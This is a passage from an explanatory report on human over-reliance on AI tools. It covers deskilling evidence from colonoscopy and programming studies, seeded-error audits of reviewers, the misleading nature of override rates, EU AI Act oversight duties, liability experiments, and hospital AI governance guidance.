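The Norwegian study was also less sensitive than its size suggests. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 procedures per phase in each experience group, which they expected to give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%. By the standard formula, that takes about 1,376 per phase, and 688 gives only about a 50% chance. The less experienced group did only 476 procedures in the last phase, and three of its seven members did 25 or fewer. Converted into detection rates, the confidence intervals include a fall of up to about 5 percentage points in either group.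 The smallest fall in the Polish interval is 1.6 points, so a real loss of 3 or 4 points would be compatible with both studies if we ignore the difference in what they counted.

A Japanese study adds a little reassurance. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists performed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some of them with AI and some without. In the procedures without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change. But ordinary improvement over three years could have hidden a loss of skill here too. Sánchez classes the Polish fall as a "signal", meaning a finding from one study or from a design open to other explanations. A better trial would randomly assign the AI to doctors, instead of to days or patients, and regularly test all the doctors without it.

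### Learning to program with AI

Never-skilling is harder to detect than deskilling, because someone who never learned a skill has no earlier score that would reveal a decline. A randomised trial can detect it by comparing learners with and without AI.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software developers 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half could use a GPT-4o-based assistant that was able to write the whole solution. All 52 then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group scored about 50%, which was 15 to 17 percentage points lower than the other group (the published figures differ). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average. This difference may have been due to chance, although four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did.

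The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a person most needs when supervising AI-written code. Developers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned.

The researchers also watched screen recordings of the AI group and identified six ways of using the assistant.

| How developers used the AI | Number | Average time | Quiz score |
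|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find or check for faults | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

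The seven developers who asked only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as those without AI. The four who had the AI find the faults in their code did worst and were also the slowest. But these groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in the subject. Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, says in its summary that the analysis does not establish that the way developers used AI caused the difference in scores. A trial that told people how to use the assistant could test this.

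The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it measures what people learned in an hour, not whether they become competent over a year. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior developers, covers a longer period but relies on the developers' own accounts. Most thought they learned less deeply with AI, and one expected "never" to be as good as programmers who grew up without it. They also asked senior colleagues fewer questions, keeping mainly to project conventions, business rules and the overall design of the software, and asked the AI the rest.

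### Remedies and the evidence for them

Professional bodies recommend several remedies, mostly based on expert opinion. Kourounis and colleagues advise periodic "AI-off" practice and training that preserves hands-on judgement. They also warn against clinicians relying on AI before they develop core competencies. The group reached these positions through discussion and did not test them.

The Polish study provides a rough, unplanned test of whether practice without AI preserves skill. After the tool was introduced, doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it. If the fall in detection was due to deskilling, that much unassisted work did not prevent it, possibly because doctors who miss a growth usually do not find out and so get little feedback.

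Practising without AI also carries a risk for patients. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 trials in which AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. At that rate, if a clinic performs 3,000 colonoscopies a year and switches the AI off for 10% of them to keep its doctors in practice, they would find no adenoma in about 24 patients in whom they would have found one with the AI. If the AI is out of service for 1% of procedures and the practice prevents a 6-point drop in the doctors' unaided detection rate, it helps fewer than two patients a year. The practice would be worthwhile if fading skill also reduced detection while the AI was on, because preventing even a 3-point drop there would help about 80 patients a year. The AI's benefit may also be smaller in everyday use, and a trial at Zhou's own hospital found none. A clinic can't tell whether AI-off days do more good than harm unless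 it knows how much the AI helps in everyday use and whether fading skill reduces detection with the AI on.

Airlines partly address this problem with simulators. Pilots fly by hand for parts of routine flights when conditions are good, which the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged since 2013, and they rehearse failures in a simulator at regular checks. In 1983, Bainbridge similarly recommended that process plant operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, where that was impractical, practise on a simulator. She also noted that a simulator cannot prepare people for faults nobody has foreseen. For endoscopists, recordings of procedures with known growths could serve as a simulator and provide the missing feedback at no risk to patients. The comparison with flying is imperfect, because a pilot on autopilot stops steering, while an endoscopist with AI still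 steers the camera all day and may just search less carefully. None of these colonoscopy studies tested practice on recordings.

Requiring competence before access to AI would protect trainees from never-skilling, but would withhold it from the doctors it helps most. In Norway, the share of procedures in which less experienced doctors found polyps was nearly 8 percentage points higher with AI, and Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving trainees priority. These doctors had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study. They showed no clear loss of skill afterwards, which is mildly encouraging for trainees who have reached that point, but the study doesn't show what happens to someone who has AI from the first day.

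Oettl and colleagues argue that AI can teach trainees, citing a study in which radiology residents scored chest X-rays with fewer errors and agreed with each other more when they had an AI tool. Fewer errors benefit patients, but this result does not show what the residents could do without the tool afterwards. Shen and Tamkin cite research in which consultants without a technical background could do data-science tasks with AI but not after it was taken away. The researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton.

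Periodic tests without AI can show that someone is losing a skill, though they do not restore it. Routine work is poorly suited to such tests because detection rates vary a good deal by chance. To have an 80% chance of noticing that one doctor's rate had fallen from 28.4% to 22.4%, a clinic would need about 825 unassisted procedures before the fall and as many after it. The Polish doctors averaged 76 each over the whole study. A fixed set of recordings with known answers would give a usable result much sooner.

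Organisations also need to make sure that people don't use AI when they are supposed to work without it. In an early pilot of the programming trial, 35% of the people in the group without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so in a second pilot with stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a platform that let them check screen recordings. The Polish centres used a simpler method, switching the AI off automatically on the days without it.

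The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned about deskilling in 2019 and has recently published a curriculum for the safe and effective use of AI. According to Pedersen and colleagues, the curriculum also covers reluctance to use AI. It is a position statement, and neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study tested training based on it.

### Skills that may safely lapse

Preserving every skill would take time that people could spend on something more useful. Oettl and colleagues argue that deskilling becomes a legitimate concern only when AI fully automates a task, which they think is a distant prospect in medicine. Until then, they expect doctors to learn from reviewing the AI's suggestions, and afterwards to move on to harder work, as mathematicians did when calculators took over arithmetic. However, they regard never-skilling as a serious threat to trainees.

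This seems to get the order wrong. A doctor who has to approve each suggestion needs enough skill to recognise a bad one. Once a system performs the task reliably by itself, losing the skill matters less. Calculators already meet that standard. They hardly ever get a sum wrong, they are cheap to replace, and people don't check their answers by hand. Schools also kept teaching arithmetic. Peh and colleagues cite research through the 1980s in which calculators, used alongside traditional teaching, did not harm pupils' pencil-and-paper skills except in one school year.

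Keyhole surgery has largely replaced open surgery for removing gallbladders. Most patients recover faster, but younger surgeons have done few open operations. Surgeons sometimes still have to switch to open surgery partway through, for example because of bleeding. A hospital can accept that most of its surgeons are out of practice at open surgery only if one who is in practice can reach the operating theatre in time.

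A skill can lapse safely when there is a reliable backup for the AI and nobody needs the skill to supervise it. The backup may be a colleague, a second system, or the option of waiting until the AI works again. A second AI is a weak backup if it runs on the same servers or tends to make the same mistakes. Most colonoscopies can wait a few days, so a clinic could cope with an AI failure even if its doctors had become worse at spotting growths. But the doctors still need that skill to supervise the AI, because someone has to judge what it marks and notice what it misses.

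Users may need to keep some of the skills a task involves but not others. A doctor who uses an AI scribe can safely become slow at typing notes, but has to remember what the patient said as long as they are the one checking the note. A profession has to be more careful about losing skills than an individual does. One doctor who has lost a skill can relearn it from a colleague, but if a whole generation stops practising it, there may be nobody left to teach it when a tool fails or turns out to be worse than people thought.

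## Monitoring reliance and assigning responsibility

A tool that did well in its pilot can become less accurate later, and the people who check it can become less careful. An organisation needs to watch for both changes, using different measurements for each.

### Measuring the tool and its users

Monitoring the tool means measuring how often its output is right. Accuracy can fall because the supplier updates the model or because of *drift*, in which the tool stays the same but the cases change, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see older patients. Rerunning a fixed set of test cases after each update shows whether the tool has changed, but it cannot reveal drift because the test cases are old. Someone also has to take a random sample of recent cases and work out the right answers without seeing the tool's.

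Monitoring users means recording how often they accept the output, how often they override it, how long they spend on each check and how many errors they catch. Software can log the first three automatically, which makes them tempting to rely on. Checking time is mainly informative at the extremes. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs 100 seconds for a 400-word note, so a reviewer who approves such notes in ten seconds has not read them in full. But two minutes on a note could mean that the reviewer read it carefully or was interrupted. Incident reports, which the Joint Commission also encourages, add detail about particular failures but leave out errors that nobody noticed.

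### Why an override rate can mislead

Suppose reviewers override 12% of a tool's outputs in its first month and 4% a year later. The table shows two hypothetical explanations, assuming 1,000 outputs in each month.

| | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Override rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 125 | 100 | 20 | 12% | 25 |
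| Later, with a better tool | 25 | 20 | 20 | 4% | 5 |
| Later, with less attentive reviewers | 125 | 35 | 5 | 4% | 90 |

With the better tool, reviewers still catch 80% of its errors and miss only five, whereas the less attentive reviewers catch 28% and miss 90. A manager who sees only the override rate cannot tell whether the tool has improved or reviewers have become less attentive. The rate could also have fallen because reviewers stopped rejecting good output. If 100 of the original 120 overrides were needless and only 20 of the later 40 are, reviewers are catching as many errors as before and under-reliance has decreased.

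A high override rate is just as ambiguous. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists about software that looks for bleeding inside the skull. Only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. This could be under-reliance, but the radiologists may have had good reason to reject its advice, since only 21 agreed that it correctly identified most bleeds and only 12 thought false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable. A survey of opinions cannot show how accurate the tool was.

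A second reviewer could re-examine a sample of accepted outputs to see how many are wrong, but this becomes slow as tools improve. In the better-tool row, only about one accepted output in 190 contains an error, so the reviewer would have to redo roughly that many cases to find one.

### Seeded errors

Airport security has a similar difficulty, because hardly any bags contain a weapon. Many airports use *threat image projection*, in which software inserts a fictitious gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener does not know which images have been altered and should flag an inserted threat like any other. The system then reveals that the threat was fictitious and records whether the screener caught it. Since the airport knows how many threats it inserted, it can measure detection even if no passenger brings a weapon. Screeners also see threats more often, which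 may help keep them attentive.

Seeded errors do the same for AI output. Suppose the department whose override rate fell to 4% plants 30 errors over a month and its reviewers catch 18. The estimated catch rate is 60%, but 30 is a small number. One common formula for the confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is

(*k* + *z*²/2) / (*n* + *z*²) ± *z* / (*n* + *z*²) × √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4)

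where *k* is the number of errors caught, *n* the number planted and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is a range from 42% to 75%, which excludes both the 80% and the 28% in the table. The tool may have improved while the reviewers became somewhat less careful.

The department can use the same result to estimate how often the tool is wrong. Suppose 20 of the 40 overrides per 1,000 outputs were correct. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, the tool made about 33 errors, and 13 got through. Across the interval, it made 27 to 47 errors, and 7 to 27 got through. Reviewers caught 100 errors in the first month, so the tool has almost certainly improved.

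These estimates depend on planted errors being as hard to notice as real ones. A reviewer may spot a swapped drug name more easily than a missing symptom, so an audit that plants only swapped names would overstate how well reviewers catch errors. The best errors to plant are ones the tool has actually made, including omissions, in roughly the proportions in which it makes them. As in the training tests described earlier, the audit should also count the correct outputs that reviewers needlessly change.

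Small audits cannot reliably detect change. If reviewers had caught 24 of 30 errors a year earlier, the drop to 18 could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 43 percentage points to a rise of 3. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60%, the department would need to plant about 80 errors in each audit. Results for individuals are even less reliable. If ten equally good reviewers receive three planted errors each and catch 60% on average, there is about an even chance that at least one will miss all three. Managers can use such an audit to judge a workflow, but they should not use it to discipline anyone.

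A wrong dose planted in a real draft could reach a patient, unlike a fictitious bomb that exists only on a screen. The safest method is to put fictitious patients or copies of closed cases into the normal queue. If reviewers would recognise these, software can plant the error in a live draft, keep the original version and block the draft from leaving the system. Once the reviewer has decided, the software reveals the error and restores the original. The audit team should test the block beforehand, leave out urgent cases and account for every planted error at the end of the day.

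Staff should know that audits take place, but not which cases they involve. Telling staff about each planted error right after their decision also reduces the risk, raised by Bainbridge, that artificial failures will destroy trust in the tool.

### What gives a reviewer real control

If an audit shows that reviewers miss many errors, the cause may be their working conditions. A reviewer who has to approve 120 letters in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, even with no breaks. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the reviewer cannot properly check every letter, even if they have been made responsible for catching errors.

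The reviewer also needs the right information. Someone who saw only the AI summary that left out the London patient's tonsillitis could not have noticed the omission. They would have needed the original letter, and it would have helped to know that the tool sometimes leaves things out. The reviewer also needs to be competent at the task, because a person who could not do it without AI will often be unable to tell when the AI has done it badly.

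Reviewers have authority to refuse if they can reject an AI output without asking permission and have another way to get the work done. A nurse who can overrule an AI's urgency rating only by calling a busy consultant will probably accept more bad ratings. An organisation can check whether reviewers have this authority in practice by looking at what happened after past refusals. If managers usually reversed them, or if people who refused often missed their productivity targets, reviewers don't have the authority that the written policy gives them.

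### Whether oversight can legitimise flawed tools

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, doubts that such reviewers provide the protection that policies promise. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that the evidence suggests people cannot perform the oversight expected of them. He concluded that the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because they create a false sense of security and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the agency's case before it could adopt the algorithm.

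Once a tool is in use, catching some of its errors is better than catching none, but Green is concerned with how the tool came to be in use. Suppose staff make errors in 5% of cases and a tool makes them in 10%. An agency could not easily defend using the tool alone, so it promises human review. The reviewers catch 40% of the tool's errors, which leaves mistakes in 6% of cases. The review helps, but the public is still worse off than before the agency adopted the tool.

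Another approach is to accept that human overseers are unreliable and design oversight to allow for this. Johann Laux, a legal scholar, argued in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of AI* (2023) that democracies have long managed fallible officials by building distrust into their institutions, and that organisations could do the same with overseers of AI. Seeded-error audits fit this approach because they are designed on the expectation that reviewers will miss some errors, and they measure how many.

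People may also want a human involved for reasons other than accuracy, such as having someone listen to their unusual circumstances. Experiments with planted errors do not measure that benefit. The benefit is a stronger reason to give people a right of appeal to someone with enough time to consider their case than to have a person routinely sign every decision.

Green's first step seems too sweeping. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants used the AI's correct verdicts about twice as often as its wrong ones, so they could to some degree tell which were correct. How well people oversee AI depends on the task and the working conditions, which makes Green's demand for evidence more useful. An organisation should measure what share of the AI's errors its reviewers catch during a pilot before it counts them as a safeguard.

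### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The company that provides a system must enable the overseers to

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor how it operates;
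- remain aware that they may be prone to automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

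According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk systems must themselves assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. These provisions cover much of what a reviewer needs, but neither mentions time, though "support" could include it.

The AI Act requires providers only to make awareness of automation bias possible, and awareness may not be enough. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues followed flawed advice despite extensive training. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider cannot control how many cases a hospital gives each reviewer. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025)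 examines enforcement. An inspector can easily confirm that a warning or a training certificate exists, but needs something like an audit with deliberately planted errors to find out whether reviewers catch mistakes.

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems used in fields such as employment, education and policing, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay. By October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

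### Guidance from Australia and the UK

Australia and the UK have issued guidance that organisations can use now. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) sets out six practices for Australian organisations that build or use AI:

1. Decide who is accountable.
2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly.
3. Measure and manage risks.
4. Share essential information.
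5. Test and monitor.
6. Maintain human control.

The centre provides a short version of the guidance for small businesses and charities and a longer one for specialists. It says that risk rises when a system acts without meaningful oversight, and rises further when the harm from a failure goes unrecognised for a long time. That is a good reason to monitor most closely where errors stay hidden longest. A customer will usually complain about a wrong bill within weeks, but an invented diagnosis may go unnoticed in a medical record for years. The centre also warns that nobody can test every use of a general-purpose system in advance, so some problems will appear only in monitoring.

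The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI*, published in May 2026, is for the committees that oversee audit and risk in UK public bodies. It consists mostly of questions for them to put to managers, such as who is accountable when AI comes embedded in another company's product, what evidence would lead the organisation to stop or redesign a pilot, and whether anyone is identifying and reducing over-reliance. The office warns that pilots can drift into live use without proper controls. It also says that judging experiments by the same value-for-money test as established technology is a "major flaw", because this can lead organisations to reject useful innovations.

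A committee would learn more about over-reliance from data on how reviewers check outputs than from a manager pointing to a training course. It could ask for the share of seeded errors that reviewers caught, the share of correct outputs they changed and the average time per check. It could also ask what happened to any staff time that the tool saved. The audit office finds that large savings have not yet appeared in government or business, since a few minutes saved on many tasks rarely add up to a usable block of time.

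### Legal reasons to agree with AI

A reviewer who has the authority to overrule an AI may still be afraid to do so. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), published by Axios, describes a mock-juror experiment led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University. More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem and whether participants learned the AI's error rate. The table shows the available results for the brain bleed.

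| What participants read | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned its error rate | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

When the AI found the lung cancer that the radiologist missed, 78.7% sided against the radiologist. The error rate in the third row is the share of the AI's all-clear results that are wrong. Bettelheim reports that information about error rates also helped radiologists who had disagreed with the AI.

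A radiologist who missed the bleed along with the AI therefore fared no worse than one who had worked without AI, but one who rejected a correct alert fared much worse. If a radiologist receives 1,000 alerts that all look false but ten are real, dismissing them all would leave ten missed bleeds, each of which could lead to a lawsuit that the AI's alert makes harder to defend. Ordering another scan for every alert protects the radiologist but gives 990 patients a scan they do not need. The patients and whoever pays for their care bear most of the cost. Bernstein is concerned that doctors will practise this kind of "defensive medicine". The override rate may also fall because doctors fear liability, even if the tool has not improved and they check its output as carefully as before.

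The experiment is limited because participants read short descriptions instead of hearing witnesses and deliberating, and because there are few real precedents for comparison. The radiologist was also wrong in every case they read. Doctors who correctly reject an AI's advice rarely end up in court, so the results show how jurors may treat a doctor who was wrong to override an AI, but they don't measure the overall risk of overriding one.

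Other experiments also suggest that agreeing with AI offers some legal protection. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to rate, on a seven-point scale, how reasonable a doctor's decision was in a case where a cancer patient came to harm. The AI had recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy, and the doctor had either followed or rejected the advice. The study included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas American courts use juries.

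Among the Americans, a doctor who followed the AI's advice to give the standard dose scored 5.45, and one who rejected it scored 4.74. But the second doctor had also departed from standard care, so the gap is not due to the AI alone. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the AI's effect better.

| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
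| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support added 0.42 points in both rows. This modest benefit applied even to unusual treatment, where legal scholars had feared that liability would deter doctors from following AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) ran the original experiment with 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, and Tacconelli and colleagues replicated its overall pattern.

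A change in workflow may reduce the pressure to agree. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study in which 282 mock jurors considered another missed brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the alert. The share was 53% when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's result. Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's result may therefore protect doctors legally as well as make them think, though a second reading takes time. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether this workflow would help when the AI also misses the problem.

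The American Medical Association (AMA) wants to change the law instead. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the association called for legislation to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended if it injures a patient. The legislation would hold hospitals, insurers and technology suppliers responsible for harmful errors by tools whose use they require. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the association is also targeting indemnity terms in contracts, which determine who pays if a patient sues.

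A broad liability shield could give doctors less personal reason to check a tool's output, and Dratsch believes that having such a reason helps to reduce automation bias. Much would depend on whether using a tool "as intended" includes checking its output. The case for making hospitals share the liability is stronger, because they choose the tool and decide how many cases each reviewer must handle.

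## Guidance in hospitals and the health professions

In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, which gives American hospitals detailed guidance on AI. CHAI is a network of more than 3,000 organisations, including health systems, technology companies and patient groups. The guidance is voluntary and covers uses ranging from diagnostic tools to billing software. CHAI added playbooks in May 2026, and in June the Joint Commission launched a certificate for hospitals that use AI responsibly.

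### The seven elements

Joint Commission and CHAI divide responsible use into seven elements:

1. Rules for using AI, and people responsible for overseeing it
2. Privacy for patients, and openness with them about AI
3. Secure data, with limits on what others may do with it
4. Regular checks on how well each tool performs
5. Voluntary, blinded reports of safety events
6. A process for finding and reducing risks and bias
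7. Training for staff

The first three resemble what hospitals already do for other software that handles patient data. The other four are more relevant to over-reliance because they concern how accurate a tool is, what happens when it fails and what its users know about it.

The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals buying AI tools to ask the vendor how it tested the tool, how it looked for bias and what limitations it knows of. Hospitals should also ask whether the vendor will adjust the tool or validate it on patients like their own. For example, software that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis may miss cases in older people if it was developed mainly on young, healthy ones.

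The hospital should then check the tool on local data, before it goes live and regularly afterwards. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for software that supports clinical decisions suggests that accuracy should differ by no more than about 5–10% between sites. A small hospital may struggle to apply that benchmark. If the vendor reports 90% accuracy and the tool is right in 42 of 50 local cases, its local accuracy is 84%, with a 95% confidence interval from 71% to 92%. The tool may therefore be as accurate as the vendor reported or much less accurate. To find out, the hospital would need to test several hundred cases or pool its results with similar hospitals.

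Hospitals should monitor riskier tools more often. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest judging risk by how close a tool is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong if it performed badly. By that test, the sepsis software needs frequent checks, while a tool that helps with paperwork needs only periodic ones. The vendor should tell the hospital about updates, since an update may call for an unplanned check. The contract should specify who does the monitoring, because some vendors supply dashboards and others supply nothing.

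*Blinded reporting* means sending details of a safety event, without identifying the patient or the hospital, to an independent organisation that can look for patterns across many hospitals. If an AI scribe invents a diagnosis once in 20,000 notes, a hospital that writes 10,000 notes a year will see the error about once every two years and may dismiss it as a one-off. Fifty such hospitals together would see about 25 cases a year. Joint Commission and CHAI prefer voluntary reports partly because they fear that new regulation would hold back innovation. AHRQ, a US government agency that works on health care quality, suggests adding AI-specific categories to incident systems and training risk managers to recognise how AI can contribute to harm or obscure its source.

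Incident reports are a poor way to find over-reliance because they leave out errors that nobody noticed. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* lists over-reliance among the early warnings that often fall outside traditional reporting. It adds that staff and patients may not know when AI is influencing care.

Training should fit the user's role and the tool. A nurse who responds to sepsis warnings needs to know which patients the software tends to miss, while a manager may need to know when to take it out of service. The guidance also recommends general AI literacy for all staff, though less firmly. By July 2026 CHAI had ranked these more sharply. Its *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a set of slides for New York health centres, lists training on the particular use as a "must have" and both general literacy and role-specific training as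 "nice to have". That order seems sensible, because flawed advice still misled the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues after 20 hours of general training.

### From playbooks to a certificate

More than 150 people who work on health AI helped develop the playbooks, according to CHAI (2026). The playbooks cover eight domains: AI policy, organisational structures, organisational resources, management of a tool over its lifetime, risk and impact assessment, data management, third-party management, and education and feedback. Each playbook turns general advice into tasks. For AI policy, a hospital starts by listing the AI tools it already uses, then drafts rules for acceptable use, names someone responsible for the policy and reviews it every year. To manage a tool over its lifetime, the hospital writes an approval checklist, sets alerts for poor performance, creates a process for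 reporting incidents and decides in advance what would make it retire the tool.

CHAI also recommends running a tool silently on live cases, then testing it in a small pilot before wider use. How much scrutiny a tool gets depends partly on a risk assessment that rates it low, medium or high on a series of questions. For example, a scheduling chatbot is rated medium on how close it is to the patient, because it affects access to care but not treatment.

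Each hospital tends to send AI vendors its own questionnaire, which makes sharing information harder for both sides. CHAI has drafted a common set of 57 yes-or-no statements, based on more than 800 questions that health systems ask. Sixteen apply to every vendor, and the rest depend on the tool's risk. A vendor could complete the set once for many hospitals, which would help small hospitals that lack the staff to investigate each product. According to CHAI's *Cross-Cutting Work Groups* page, the next step is a pilot with vendors and health systems, so nobody yet knows whether hospitals will accept a set completed for another hospital.

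The certificate covers five areas, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*: governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency with education and training. It certifies the organisation and does not validate any particular AI tool. Ken Grubbs, who runs certification at the Joint Commission, told Healthcare Dive that it was deliberately "not too prescriptive" and lets organisations decide how to meet its principles. This makes it easier for a small rural hospital to apply, but two certified hospitals may do quite different things, so a patient can learn little from the certificate about how either one checks its AI.

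In July 2026, Hackensack Meridian Health, the largest health network in New Jersey, became the first to earn the certificate. The Joint Commission evaluated its governance, data protection, monitoring, staff training, information for patients, and handling of risk and bias. The network says it teaches staff general AI literacy, trains them for their specific roles, and evaluates and monitors its tools. Its announcement contains no figures on errors, patient outcomes or how staff use the tools.

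Health organisations need some kind of structure for making decisions about AI. In a survey of physicians published in spring 2026, only 8% said that their organisation's process for these decisions was clear and that they understood its policies, Healthcare Dive reported. But there is political resistance to adding more structure. US government officials criticised CHAI in 2025, arguing that it would burden health start-ups with regulation and make patients worse off.

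### What hospitals have to measure

The background section of the 2025 guidance says that over-reliance could weaken human judgement and lead to depersonalised care, but none of the seven elements requires a hospital to measure it. The monitoring element is about the tool's accuracy, reliability and data. The closest it comes to covering over-reliance is a recommendation to assess outcomes relevant to the tool's use and "confidence in AI tool outputs". A hospital could take this as a reason to study its clinicians, but could also satisfy it by testing the software. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2026) similarly describes monitoring in terms of a model's performance, fairness and usability.

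CHAI's later material comes closer. The playbook on managing a tool over its lifetime covers clinician override, and the testing framework recommends several measures that involve users:

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion time | How long users take with the tool | Whether they got faster by checking less |
| Safety-related overrides | Outputs that clinicians rejected or changed as potentially unsafe | Unsafe outputs that they accepted |
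| Clinicians' ratings of outputs | Helpfulness, correctness, completeness and possible harm | Whether a busy clinician would notice the harm |

The third measure comes from a study in which clinicians rated 426 answers from a medical question-answering tool. Among other things, they judged whether an answer could harm a patient if someone followed it blindly. Their ratings show how dangerous blind acceptance would be, but not how common it is.

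The override measure can even make over-reliance look like improvement. CHAI sets no benchmark for it but recommends tracking the trend and taking corrective action so that unsafe outputs do not recur. Like the override rates discussed earlier, the count falls when clinicians become careless as well as when the tool improves. To tell which has happened, the hospital would need to know how many unsafe outputs clinicians failed to catch. None of the recommended measures records that number or the number of correct outputs that clinicians needlessly reject.

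CHAI's risk tool has a related weakness. On the question of human review, version 2 rates the risk as low if a relevant expert always reviews the output before anyone acts on it, medium if review is optional and high if there is none. But an expert can review everything and still miss most errors. If AI drafts 10,000 messages to patients a year, 2% contain a serious error and physicians catch about 30% of those errors, as they did in the study by Biro and colleagues, about 140 flawed messages still reach patients. A hospital would do better to base the rating on the share of errors its reviewers catch in a test. CHAI (2026) refined the questions in version 3, released in September, and says its work on risk monitoring is still to come.

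The certificate might fill the gap, since Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists "responsible use" among the things a hospital must monitor and evaluate. But neither the launch announcements nor Hackensack Meridian's account mentions a required measure of how often clinicians accept wrong output or reject correct output. A hospital could add one without other changes by planting errors in its existing quality checks and reporting the share that clinicians catch to the committee that reviews the tool's accuracy.

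Christopher Lee, a nurse at UCLA Health who helped to develop the playbooks, says governance still has to evolve in the area of "meaningful human oversight". In CHAI's *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026), he recommends involving frontline staff from the first evaluation of a tool to the decision whether to keep it. He also warns against filling the time AI saves with more work. This warning is relevant to over-reliance because nurses who are given more patients after AI is installed have less time to check it.

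No published outcome data show that the guidance, the playbooks or the certificate has reduced errors or over-reliance. It is early to expect any, because the Joint Commission launched the certificate only in June 2026. Comparing certified hospitals with others would not show whether certification helped, because hospitals that volunteer are probably better organised to begin with. A more informative study would measure catch rates and patient harm in the same hospitals before and after they prepare for certification, and compare them with hospitals that apply a year later.

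### A specialty's view of its own risks

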